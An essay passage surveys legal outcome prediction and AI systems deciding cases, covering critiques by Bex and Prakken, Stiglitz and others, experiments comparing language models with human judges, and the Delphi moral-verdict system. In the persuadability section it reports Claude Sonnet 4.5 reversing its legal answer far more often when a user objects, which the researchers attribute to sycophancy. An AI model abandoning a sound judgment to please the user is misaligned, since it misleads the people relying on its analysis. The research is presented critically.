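Suppose a model has been right in 80 percent of the cases in which it predicted "violation", and it now predicts "violation" in a new case. Bex and Prakken say it doesn't follow that there is an 80 percent chance that a judge would find a violation in this case. The 80 percent is the model's accuracy across all the cases in which it predicts "violation", and the new case may differ from most of them.

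Bex and Prakken give the example of a man called Giovanni. Suppose 80 percent of people with an Italian first name are Italian. If we know only his first name, it's reasonable to put the chance that he is Italian at 80 percent. Then we learn that he has a Dutch surname. The 80 percent is still true of people with Italian first names, but we can no longer apply it to him. A judge is always in this position, because she has read the file and so knows other facts about the case besides the model's prediction. Bex and Prakken conclude that the prediction doesn't show her what a rational judge would normally decide.

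Their argument shows that a judge can't simply adopt the 80 percent as her own estimate, but the prediction may still be useful. Giovanni's first name is still some evidence that he is Italian, and a careful person would combine it with the surname. Combining the prediction with her own view of the case is difficult because the judge doesn't know how much of what she has read the model has already taken into account, so she could easily count the same fact twice. Knowing more also doesn't always lead to better decisions. In the bail research, most judges who overruled an algorithm did worse than the algorithm, although they had information that it lacked.

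### What consistency would mean

People who want judges to use forecasts often say that forecasts would make decisions more consistent. Bex and Prakken show that "consistent" can mean several things, and that forecasts help with some kinds of consistency more than others.

Consistency can mean that different judges would decide the same case in the same way. A court could guarantee this by giving every judge the same model and ordering them to follow its predictions. But some of the decisions the model learned from may have been wrong, and the judges would all repeat those errors. A court could instead let judges consult the model and make up their own minds. Bex and Prakken doubt that this would be harmless, because judges might feel pressure to accept the prediction as the legally correct answer and might think less hard about the case.

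It can also mean that judges decide similar cases in the same way. But a model's measure of similarity may differ from a judge's. A model that counts phrases could treat two judgments as nearly identical when they differ by one word that changes the legal result. It could also separate two cases because of a legally unimportant difference.

Bex and Prakken's last sense of the word is the gambler's. Someone who bets on many cases wants to be right as often as possible overall, and usually knows nothing about each case except the model's prediction and track record. It makes sense for the gambler to follow the model, but a judge also has the case file.

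They add that we have no reason to assume in advance that a model would make judges more consistent. That's a fair point about the burden of proof, but judges in some courts do disagree often, as Norris found for Canadian refugee appeals. An applicant who loses because of which judge heard her case has a serious complaint, and a court that rejects forecasts still has to answer it.

### Fewer errors or justice in the case

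Bex and Prakken ask whether it would be rational for a judge to follow the model if researchers proved that judges make fewer mistakes by always following it than by studying each case. They think the answer depends on what a court is for.

Bex and Prakken compare a court with a bank. A bank wants to limit its losses over thousands of loans, so it makes sense for the bank to treat a customer as a member of a group with a known default rate. The customer wants the bank to consider facts about her that the group rate leaves out. A court can reason like the bank if its main aim is a low error rate over many cases. But if it mainly aims to do justice to the person in front of it, Bex and Prakken think the prediction is irrelevant to the decision.

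They concede that if a court chose to aim for fewer errors, and someone could show that the model reduced them, they would have no objection in principle to relying on it. Their remaining objections are practical. Proving that errors had fallen would be hard. Current procedure probably requires judges to consider the particulars of each case and to give reasons, which an opaque model can't supply. If judges used the prediction as only one input among several, errors might not fall after all.

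The contrast between the two aims may be less sharp than the bank example suggests. Suppose judges get 15 cases in 100 wrong and a model gets 10 wrong. Before anyone knows which cases these are, each litigant is less likely to get a wrong decision from the model. A litigant who cares mainly about getting the right result could therefore choose the model without caring about the court's long-run average. The bank's customer is in a different position because the bank is protecting its own money rather than trying to give her what she is owed.

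Even if a model makes fewer errors than a judge, there are two reasons to prefer the judge. Litigants want someone to listen to their side and explain the decision, as well as a correct result. A model's errors may also fall repeatedly on people whose cases share some feature. The court would then be treating a group unjustly, whereas random errors are only bad luck for each person.

Bex and Prakken see more promise in explanations than in predictions. They have in mind systems that apply a model of legal reasoning to the facts and can set out the steps. A judge could treat such an explanation like an article in a law journal, reading the argument and deciding whether it's any good. It would then be irrelevant that the explanation came with a prediction. A high match rate wouldn't show that the explanations were sound, so legal experts would have to rate them, and researchers would have to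 test whether judges who read them decide better. Researchers in the Netherlands ran such studies in the late 1980s and 1990s, with civil servants who decided claims for social benefits. Bex and Prakken say these studies have since become rare, perhaps because a match rate is much easier to calculate.

### When judges follow the model

A forecast of the weather doesn't change the weather, but a forecast of a ruling can change the ruling if the judge sees it. Suppose judges follow the model in a share f of cases and ignore it in the rest, where it matches their decisions at its old rate m. Then:

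new match rate = f + (1 − f) × m

If the old rate was 79 percent and judges follow the model half the time, the new rate is about 90 percent. If they always follow it, the rate is 100 percent, as Bex and Prakken point out. The formula does not depend on whether the decisions are correct. Even a terrible model would reach 100 percent if every judge always followed it, and a court that looked only at the rate would think the model had improved.

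The next problem arises when someone retrains the model on rulings that followed its own predictions. Suppose a type of claim comes up 100 times a year and four judges in five reject it. In the first year, the record shows 80 rejections and 20 successes. The model learns to predict rejection, and from the second year onwards every judge follows it. After five years, the record shows 480 rejections in 500 cases, or 96 percent. One judge in five would have ruled the other way, and may have been right, but a researcher who looked at this record would see a court that almost entirely agrees. Judges have also stopped making the rulings that could have corrected the model.

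A court could limit the damage by withholding the forecast in a random sample of cases. Researchers could use the decisions in those cases to test and retrain the model. This would preserve a record of how judges decide without forecasts, though it wouldn't show which decisions were right.

Bex and Prakken worry that if judges followed a model's predictions for long enough, lawyers would come to treat those predictions as correct by definition. The law would then have become a version of the game Hart calls "scorer's discretion", with the model as scorer. The only rule of that game is that the score is whatever the scorer says, so it makes no sense to ask whether the scorer made a mistake. In an ordinary game the scorer also has the last word, but can still get the score wrong because there is a scoring rule.

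The legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt argues in *Law, Prediction and Uncertainty* that some gap between past and future decisions is desirable in a constitutional democracy, because the law has to develop. A model scores best when new cases resemble old ones, so a very high score could mean that development has stalled, or only that the law in some area is settled and works well. To tell which, we would need to know whether anyone had put a good argument for change to the court and how the court responded.

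Judges could defer to forecasts even if no one orders them to. According to Stiglitz, Chief Justice Roberts said in March 2026 that it might take "a great deal of courage" for a judge to rule against a confident prediction of who should win.

### Suits that nobody brings

Forecasts can also affect the law before a case reaches a judge. Stiglitz accepts that they benefit litigants. When both sides expect the same result, they are more likely to settle, which saves them money and leaves the court more time for difficult cases. People who understand their obligations are also more likely to meet them.

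Stiglitz worries that forecasts are based on past decisions, while some of the most valuable lawsuits ask a court to depart from them. His main example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Supreme Court held that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional. The Court had approved "separate but equal" facilities in *Plessy v. Ferguson* in 1896, and it had avoided reconsidering that ruling in the years just before *Brown*. Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case for the families, doubted that a majority would overrule *Plessy*. Stiglitz thinks a model trained on the Court's record would probably have predicted that the families would lose.

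But they sued anyway, as Stiglitz acknowledges. Campaigners for legal change may accept a small chance of winning because a win would help millions of people. A low forecast is more likely to deter someone who is suing only for herself. Suppose she would receive $100,000 if she won, and suing costs $20,000. If she thinks she has a 30 percent chance, she can expect $30,000 on average, so she would sue. If a model then gives her a 10 percent chance, she can expect only $10,000, so she sensibly drops the claim. But if the model is well calibrated, about one in ten people in her position would have won, and some of those wins would have changed the law a little. Stiglitz thinks most legal change probably happens in small steps like these, when a court distinguishes an earlier decision rather than overruling it.

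Another drawback of settlements is that they don't produce opinions, so the public loses the explanation of the law that a court usually gives when it decides a case. Stiglitz cites research which found that state courts were deciding fewer cases about online consumer contracts, and that the law on them was developing less as a result. He adds that the process may partly correct itself. With fewer new opinions to train on, models would become less accurate, parties would misjudge their chances more often, and more cases would go to court. He doesn't assume that this result would be healthy.

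This argument is about how much people rely on forecasts, and Stiglitz doesn't estimate how many suits forecasts have prevented. Lawyers have always told clients to drop weak claims. A model would make that advice cheaper and probably more accurate, so the effect he describes is likely real but might be small.

### Prediction in place of persuasion

Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, object to the whole approach. They compare outcome predictors to a system that forecasts a storm's path from records of 10,000 earlier storms, without understanding the atmosphere. An outcome predictor of this kind treats a judge as something that turns briefs into rulings. They call this a jurisprudence of behaviourism, after the school of psychology that studied behaviour as a response to stimuli and set aside what went on in the mind. A lawyer who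 thinks this way looks for whatever input produces the desired ruling, whether or not it is a good argument.

Much of Pasquale and Cashwell's article is about the Strasbourg model built by Aletras and colleagues, who had suggested that a court could use such a system to find the applications most likely to involve a violation and deal with them first. Pasquale and Cashwell reply that the most predictive group of words for Article 8 included "son" and "russian". A court that used the model to set priorities might therefore move a case about a son ahead of a similar case about a daughter. Prediction could most directly replace persuasion here, because if a low score keeps an application at the back of the queue for years, the applicant's lawyer may never get to make the argument that would have won.

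Pasquale and Cashwell go too far when they suggest that a researcher with enough data about the judges' breakfasts and shirt buttons could also have reached 79 percent accuracy. They reason that some irrelevant facts will always match the outcomes by chance. That is true of the cases a model trains on, but Aletras and colleagues tested their model on cases kept out of training, where chance patterns mostly fail to predict outcomes. Pasquale and Cashwell's other complaint, that the court wrote both the model's input and the decision, is much harder to answer.

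They also describe a conflict between two uses of the same finding. Suppose an analyst discovers that a court wrongly rejects most claims from a certain group. She could publish this as evidence of bias, or sell it to law firms, which would then turn away clients from that group because their claims are likely to fail. The forecast would be accurate, but the bias would become harder to see because fewer of those claims would reach the court.

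Defenders of algorithms often reply that a judge's mind is a black box too. Pasquale and Cashwell answer that judges have to explain important decisions, and that people can question and rebuke a judge who discriminates. They also expect richer litigants to get the best software. If the tools do become reliable, they want every party to a dispute to have equal access to them, and they want lawyers who use one during a case to tell the judge and the other side.

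### The case for forecasts

Other scholars are much more hopeful. The law professor Benjamin Alarie coined the term "legal singularity" for a future in which better data and prediction remove nearly all uncertainty about what the law requires. He and Abdi Aidid developed the idea in a 2023 book, and Stiglitz quotes their hope for "a deepened understanding of real-time legal rights and obligations".

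Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett made a related argument in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017). A rule, such as a speed limit of 50, is easy to follow but sometimes fits badly, since 50 may be too fast in fog and needlessly slow on an empty road. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", fits every situation, but drivers can't be sure what it requires until a court has ruled. Casey and Niblett think prediction could give people the advantages of both through what they call microdirectives, such as an exact speed limit for the current road and weather.

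A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may have nowhere to get advice on whether her landlord can keep her deposit. A cheap forecast that is right 75 percent of the time could help her a great deal, even if a good lawyer would do better. Pasquale and Cashwell's worry about expensive software is a better reason to make such tools widely available than to keep them from her.

Defenders can also use equal treatment to argue for showing forecasts to judges. Suppose a judge drafts her decision before seeing a forecast of how her colleagues would have ruled. If the two differ, she can reread the file and ask whether she has a good reason to disagree. She would still base her final decision on the law, so Hart's objection wouldn't apply, and the check might catch a mistake she made when she was tired. It wouldn't catch mistakes that her colleagues share. It might also push judges towards the majority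 view even when they had good reasons to depart from it, which is the pressure Roberts described. A court could test whether forecasts improve decisions by giving them to some judges and not others, and having experts compare the results.

Microdirectives are harder to defend if they come from predicted rulings alone. A driver who wanted to show that her speed limit was wrong could compare it only with another prediction. Somebody would still have to decide what the limits are meant to achieve, including how much delay is worth accepting to prevent a death.

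### Rules and practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists systems as high-risk if they help courts to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. Under its preamble, AI may support judges, but people must make the final decision. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, they will include oversight by people who understand the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This listing covers systems that courts use or that others use on their behalf, so it doesn't cover a forecast that a law firm buys for a client.

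The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* reports a US appeals court opinion from February 2026 in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*. The trial judge had told the Wall Street Journal that he used AI to help with parts of a case about Texas election law, though the appeals court wasn't sure that it was this case. Judge Edith Jones quoted a senator's view that AI must not be a substitute for legal judgment, and added that the public must not get the impression that federal judges outsource their judgment to AI tools. Her remarks don't distinguish between asking an AI tool to summarise a long record and asking it who should win, and Hart's argument applies only to the second.

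Courts can also make themselves harder to predict. Stiglitz notes that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. names the judges for a case about two months before argument, while three other appeals courts wait until the morning of the hearing. A court that wanted fewer forecasts could name its judges later, leave its opinions unsigned, or stop publishing dissents, as the EU's Court of Justice already does. He favours some middle level of predictability and warns that the deeper changes could affect how judges decide as well as how predictable they are.

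A French law passed in 2019 forbids anyone to reuse judges' names to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional behaviour, and it carries criminal penalties. A model like Stiglitz's, which forecasts each justice's vote, would be illegal if it did the same for named French judges. The ban protects judges from litigants who want to shop for a sympathetic one, but it also stops researchers from checking whether a particular judge is unusually harsh. The New York bail study relied on comparing lenient judges with strict ones, so its approach would be hard to repeat in France using judges' names.

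## How AI systems do when asked to decide cases

Researchers can ask a language model to forecast what a court will do, or to say how the court should decide. Scoring the second kind of answer against the court's actual decision would test forecasting again, so researchers need another standard, and they have chosen very different ones.

### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real war crimes case. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether an earlier decision supported the lower court's ruling or went against it. Each judge saw only one of the four resulting versions.

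The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rate at which they upheld the lower court differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy considerations but never the defendant's characteristics.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o and found the reverse. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and sympathy did not. Law students had shown the same pattern. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, but none worked.

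This experiment measures what changes a decision but has no correct answers to compare decisions with, so we still have to say what ought to change them. Sympathy seems easy to rule out, since the defendant's character had no bearing on the legal issue. It is harder to say how much the precedent should matter. Spamann and Klöhn describe their precedent as weak, and a good lawyer gives a weak precedent only a little weight. GPT-4o may have given it too much.

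The human results also come from a small group. Spamann and Klöhn report 32 judges and Posner and Saran count 31, so only about 16 judges saw each defendant. The gap between the defendants amounts to roughly seven judges' decisions. With so few judges, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the precedent.

### A car accident and two states' laws

In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. The accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, both parties lived in the other state, and the judge had to choose which state's law applied. The choice mattered because one state's law capped the damages the injured person could receive.

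Half of the versions placed the judge in Wyoming, where the rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. The rest used South Dakota, which has a standard that leaves the judge more discretion, applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann also varied whether the materials made the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did.

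In *Silicon Formalism*, a follow-up to their first study, Posner and Saran gave the case to language models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct result every time, compared with 52 percent of the time for the judges. Some other models made errors. Like Klerman and Spamann, Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error, but they warned that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a standard may be using the discretion it allows.

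The judges could have scored close to 52 percent either by guessing between the two states or by consistently applying a single rule. Suppose that equal numbers of judges saw each version and that every judge chose whichever law compensated the injured person in full. That law was correct in half of the versions, so they would have scored 50 percent. They would also have scored 50 percent if they had all applied the law of the place of the accident, which was right in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota.

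According to Klerman and Spamann's 2021 working paper, many judges chose full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. They may have been trying to be fair to an injured person. Spamann and Klerman's 2023 summary also reports that judges who were supposed to use the modern standard tended to follow the older place-of-accident rule. Applying the wrong state's test looks more like habit or a mistake.

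GPT-5's training text could have included a discussion of the case that helped it, because Klerman and Spamann published their study years before the model's release. But a capable model could probably apply a rule this simple without that help. The perfect score is good evidence that GPT-5 can apply a clear legal test to clear facts, but much weaker evidence of how it would decide cases in which the law is unsettled or witnesses disagree.

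### Two readings of the same gap

One way to read these results is that the models are better judges because human judges make mistakes. They misapply the test or let a likeable defendant sway them, and somebody loses a case they should win under the law.

The other reading is that experienced judges know when a rule would produce a bad result and apply it less strictly. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Eric Posner raised this possibility. He asked his audience whether they would want law students, who apply the law as rigidly as the models do, to be judges.

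We would expect a gap between the judges' decisions and the legally correct ones under either reading, so we can't use the size of the gap to determine which is right. We need a standard of good judging that doesn't come from the experiment. If a good judge applies the law as written, GPT-5 did perfectly in the accident case. But if capping this plaintiff's damages would be so unfair that a judge should refuse to do it, then the judges who ignored the cap decided well, and GPT-5 decided badly in every version where the law required a cap.

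The experiments offer some hints that the judges in the war crimes study made mistakes. If those judges had thought it right to consider the war criminal's character, they could have said so in their reasons, but they didn't. Sympathy also had no detectable effect in the accident case, which is odd if judges generally use it to temper rules. However, judges may leave such considerations out of their opinions because the profession expects legal reasons, even when they have good grounds for considering them.

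Posner calls these legal reasons the "official story" of the law, and says AI systems learn from it without access to what really motivated the judges. A model trained on published opinions could therefore be more formalistic than the judges who wrote them. If judges often soften rules for good reasons they don't write down, the model has little chance to learn when to do the same.

### When the better advocate wins

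A judge should listen to both sides' arguments, but the result shouldn't depend too much on which side has the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how well models meet this standard. They used 15 appeals in which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose split decisions because competent lawyers had disagreed about the right answer.

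Four models played the advocates and wrote 1,200 short arguments, covering both sides of every case. Suttle and Lillis then gave the facts and two opposing arguments, written by different advocates, to 20 judge models, some of which were the same model with more or less reasoning switched on. Each advocate appeared on either side at random. If the judge model ignored the quality of the arguments, each advocate should win about half the time, so they measured how far the results departed from that:

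persuadability = |wins by advocate A − wins by advocate B| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the score is 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25. The score runs from 0, when the two advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when one of them always wins.

Every judge model could be persuaded to some extent. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and about 90 percent of the time, depending on the judge model. A low win rate may mean that the model formed its own view of the case, or that it can't tell a good argument from a bad one and so chooses almost at random. To distinguish between these explanations, Suttle and Lillis ran two more tests. They gave each model only an argument against the answer it had reached without any arguments, and they swapped the order of the two sides.

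| Judge model | Strongest advocate beats weakest | One-sided argument changes the answer | Swapping the order changes the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 7% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 11% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 76% | 16% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 82% | 58% |

The last two results for Gemini come from version 3.1, because the earlier version was no longer available. GPT-5-nano had the lowest persuadability in the table, but this doesn't show that it judged independently. A one-sided argument nearly always changed its answer, and swapping the order changed the winner in more than half of the trials. Gemini also had a low score, but it mostly kept its answer in both of those tests, so it probably did judge independently.

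Suttle and Lillis conclude that the order of the arguments affected all of the models, but their results don't quite support this for Gemini. A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Without any arguments, Gemini gave its usual answer to a case 92 percent of the time, so two runs would disagree 8 to 15 percent of the time anyway. The 11 percent in the table falls within that range. Claude gave its usual answer 97 percent of the time, which would explain changes in at most 6 percent of cases, so the order probably did matter for Claude.

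Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 11 percent of the time when it received only the opposing argument, and 55 percent of the time when the conversation also included its own earlier answer and the argument came as the user's reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute the higher rate to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. A judge who objected to Claude's first answer and then got it to agree would have learned very little about the case.

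The standard in these tests, unlike in the accident case, is whether a decision stays the same when something legally irrelevant changes. Researchers can check this without knowing who should have won. An advocate's skill is harder to classify as irrelevant, because a better argument may contain a better legal point. When Suttle and Lillis showed an advocate the real lawyers' arguments, it won slightly more often against a copy of itself that hadn't seen them, which suggests that legal content had some effect. People pay for good lawyers because they expect them to make a difference in real courts too. Suttle and Lillis tested no human judges, so we can't say whether the stronger advocate's 67 percent win rate is worse than what happens there.

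### Whose philosophy of law

Two competent judges can read the same statute and reach different results because one follows its text and the other its purpose. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise and apply such differences. They chose 110 Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. Three annotators with legal training answered 14 questions about each opinion, such as whether it put text above purpose, or strict rules above practical consequences.

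The annotators agreed with each other 69 percent of the time, and the best models agreed with them almost as often. The annotators agreed with each other only 51 percent of the time on whether an opinion favoured formal equality or correcting existing disadvantages. The models tended to have trouble with the same questions as the annotators.

Zheng and colleagues then used each justice's earlier opinions to build a profile of that justice's legal philosophy. They gave models the profile without the justice's name, along with the case's facts and legal question, and asked how the justice would answer. Each case included one justice from each side, so a model with no profile would score exactly 50 percent. With the profiles, the models averaged 62 percent, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71 percent.

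This is again a match rate, measured against what the justice actually decided. It shows that models can use a description of someone's legal philosophy to predict that person's decisions, though not very reliably. It isn't evidence about which philosophy a judge ought to hold.

Without a profile, the models gave the Court's answer in 91 percent of cases. Zheng and colleagues think the models were mostly recalling the decisions rather than judging the cases well. Even models given a dissenter's profile gave the dissenter's answer only 41 percent of the time. A model asked to decide a well-known case as a textualist might therefore reach the Court's actual result and give textualist reasons for it.

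If nobody specifies a philosophy, the outcome depends on the model's defaults. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems advised whether to break a contract when a more profitable deal came along and the other party could receive full compensation. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. The systems were giving advice rather than deciding cases, but the same problem could arise in court. If every judge in a country used GPT-5, their decisions might be very consistent, but they could all have been the opposite if the judges had used Claude.

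### Asking a chatbot what a word means

Some judges have asked models the narrower question of what words in a legal text ordinarily mean. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, wrote a separate opinion in a case about whether an insurance policy that covered "landscaping" covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. He had asked a chatbot about the word, and he suggested that judges might use such tools to interpret legal texts. The idea appeals to textualists, who think courts should read a law as reasonable people would have understood it when it was written.

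Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, explain the method with the example of a sign that reads "no vehicles in the park." A researcher can ask a model what share of the public would call a bicycle or a pushchair a vehicle, or can compare the lists of numbers by which the model represents "bicycle" and "vehicle" to measure how close the words are. Results from both approaches correlated with a survey of 2,800 English speakers. The standard is therefore what ordinary people say, and the model is used in place of a survey.

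AI systems may not be reliable substitutes for judges. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that models' interpretations of legal texts were unstable and often differed from people's. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes a project by a researcher named Chen, who queried ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude over 800,000 times and concluded that their answers were arbitrary and inconsistent over time.

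Pruss and Allen argue that even if a model could someday reproduce ordinary people's understanding accurately, judges still shouldn't treat its output as evidence of what the law means. One of their reasons is that a judge would still have to choose which model to ask and how to word the question, much as judges now choose between dictionary definitions. In 2022 a Florida judge struck down a mask requirement on public transport after choosing the narrower of two dictionary meanings of "sanitation", and other researchers who analysed the word's meaning reached the opposite conclusion.

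Pruss and Allen also argue that applying a legal word always involves values. Nearly everyone would call an ambulance a vehicle, but to decide whether the sign should keep one away from a person having a heart attack, a judge has to consider what the rule is for. They also think that crowdsourcing the meaning of a law has no democratic legitimacy, because the people whose words trained the model never voted on the law and nobody asked them how it should apply.

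A textualist could reply that the legislature supplies the legitimacy and the judge is only trying to find out what its words meant to readers. That's a good reply when the dispute is about usage. If an insurer and its customer disagree about "landscaping", what an ordinary customer would have thought the word covered matters, and a survey could help. Newsom also proposed the chatbot as one tool among several. But the reply doesn't help with the ambulance, where everyone agrees on what the word means and the judge still has to decide what the rule requires.

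### Opinions that persuade experts

The law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a more general test in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). A program and several human judges would write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of legal experts would compare them without knowing who had written which. Volokh thinks we should in principle accept the program as a judge if it wins regularly and its owners can protect it from hackers. He suggests trying such programs first in arbitration, where the parties agree to have a private decision-maker settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association has since developed an AI system to decide arbitration cases.

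Volokh's test measures persuasion rather than correctness. Measuring persuasion makes sense in hard cases, where experts have no agreed answer to check a decision against. Lawyers also assess human judges partly by whether their opinions are convincing, so the test arguably applies to programs a standard we already use for people.

But a persuasive opinion can reach the wrong result. In a hypothetical example, one program decides 80 percent of cases correctly. The experts accept 90 percent of its correct opinions and 60 percent of its incorrect ones, or 84 percent overall. Another program decides only 60 percent correctly but writes better, so the experts accept 95 percent of its correct opinions and 90 percent of its incorrect ones, or 93 percent overall. The second program scores higher despite deciding fewer cases correctly.

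Human judges can also write well in support of bad rulings, but a good legal opinion from a person is some evidence of a sound decision, because both probably depend on much the same training and experience. We have less reason to assume this about a language model. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, the advocates wrote arguments for randomly assigned sides, and the stronger advocates still won more often.

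### Experts as raters

Another approach is to have experts rate the program's explanations, as Bex and Prakken's preference for explanations over predictions would require. A well-known model is the evaluation of MYCIN, a program built at Stanford University in the 1970s that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues asked eight specialists to rate treatments for ten patients with meningitis, without telling them which treatments came from MYCIN and which from doctors. The specialists rated 65 percent of MYCIN's treatments as acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

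Hiding the source keeps the raters' opinions of computers from affecting the scores, and including the doctors provides a comparison, without which 65 percent would have looked like a poor result. But the trial also shows how much the scores depend on the raters, who rejected more than a third of the treatments proposed by even the best-rated doctor. Researchers could in principle check the raters' judgments by following patients to see which treatments worked, but they usually have no such check in law.

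Legal raters may disagree even more. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the judge models did. The judge models also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it the worst. A larger panel would average out random disagreement, but not a preference that most lawyers share, such as a liking for confident prose.

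The explanations may also leave out what drove the decision. Posner doubts that a model's stated reasons are the real basis for its decisions, and the judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned the defendant's character in their reasons. A rater could have found one of these judges' opinions excellent without suspecting that a less likeable defendant might have lost.

Researchers could address some of these problems by combining expert ratings with experiments. They could have the program write an opinion for each side of every case. If the raters found the two equally convincing, a high rating would show only that the program wrote well. Researchers could also change one detail of a case at a time and check whether the decision changed. It should change when a legally important fact changes, but not when only the defendant's likeability or the order of the arguments does. Experts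 would have to agree beforehand on which facts mattered, but that is often easier than agreeing on who should win.

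## AI moral systems trained to predict human verdicts

Researchers have also trained models on ordinary people's moral verdicts, using much the same methods as for court decisions. These models take a description of an act and predict how people would judge it. If the aim is to describe public opinion, this is just forecasting. But if a chatbot uses the prediction to advise someone, or a self-driving car uses it to choose between two accidents, it matters whether people's judgments are right.

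### How Delphi works

The best-known system of this kind is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021 along with a paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a revised version. Delphi outputs "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" for "killing a bear to please a child".

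Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million situations and statements with verdicts attached. Jiang and colleagues built it from four existing datasets, the largest of which supplied about 1.5 million entries. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) traces much of the text to Reddit, including a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The verdicts came from crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. Where the datasets record who the workers were, most were white Americans.

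Software produced many of the 1.7 million entries by rewording others. For example, it turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and attached the label "no, it is kind". People therefore made fewer than 1.7 million separate judgments.

Jiang and colleagues started with a Google language model that already had extra training on common-sense questions, and trained it further on the Norm Bank. Talat and colleagues describe the usual method, which adjusts the model to make this total as small as possible:

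loss = −log p(verdict 1 | situation 1) − log p(verdict 2 | situation 2) − …

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the verdict in the data. With natural logarithms, a verdict given a probability of 90 percent adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given 10 percent adds about 2.3. The formula penalises the model for giving a low probability to a crowdworker's verdict, whether or not that verdict was right.

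Given a situation, the trained model outputs a class (good, bad or up to the individual) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". Given a statement such as "women cannot be scientists", it predicts whether people would agree and adds a phrase such as "no, women can".

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi matched crowdworkers' labels 92.8 percent of the time on examples kept out of training. But their description of the method suggests that this figure comes from a more lenient test, in which three crowdworkers read each of 1,000 outputs and voted on whether it was plausible. Two different verdicts on the same act can both be plausible, so this test measures whether crowdworkers find Delphi's verdicts acceptable more than whether they would give the same verdicts themselves.

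On the same measure, GPT-4 scored 79.5 percent without examples from the Norm Bank. The older GPT-3 scored 60.2 percent without examples and 82.8 percent with some in its prompt. Part of Delphi's lead may therefore come from learning what kind of answer the crowdworkers expected, and the comparison doesn't show how current models would do.

Delphi's failures were easy to find. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but called spending $15 billion wasteful. Visitors to the website also got it to produce racist and sexist verdicts, and the institute added a disclaimer within days. According to Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi had trouble judging illegal acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry. It also called eating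 with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

To measure bias in Delphi, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 percent of the statements overall and 6 percent of those about groups such as poor, homeless and wealthy people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2 percent. Some of the original rejections may therefore have reflected how the world treats poor people rather than views about what they deserve.

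### Whether an average can be a moral standard

Talat and colleagues object to the whole task and call any such model "unsafe at any accuracy". A first version of their critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), appeared the month after Delphi did. They argue that a model like Delphi can at best match a poll of the same people taken at the same time. This could be useful for describing opinion, but "it's wrong" is a claim about what people ought to do, so a system that outputs it gives moral instructions even if its developers meant only to describe.

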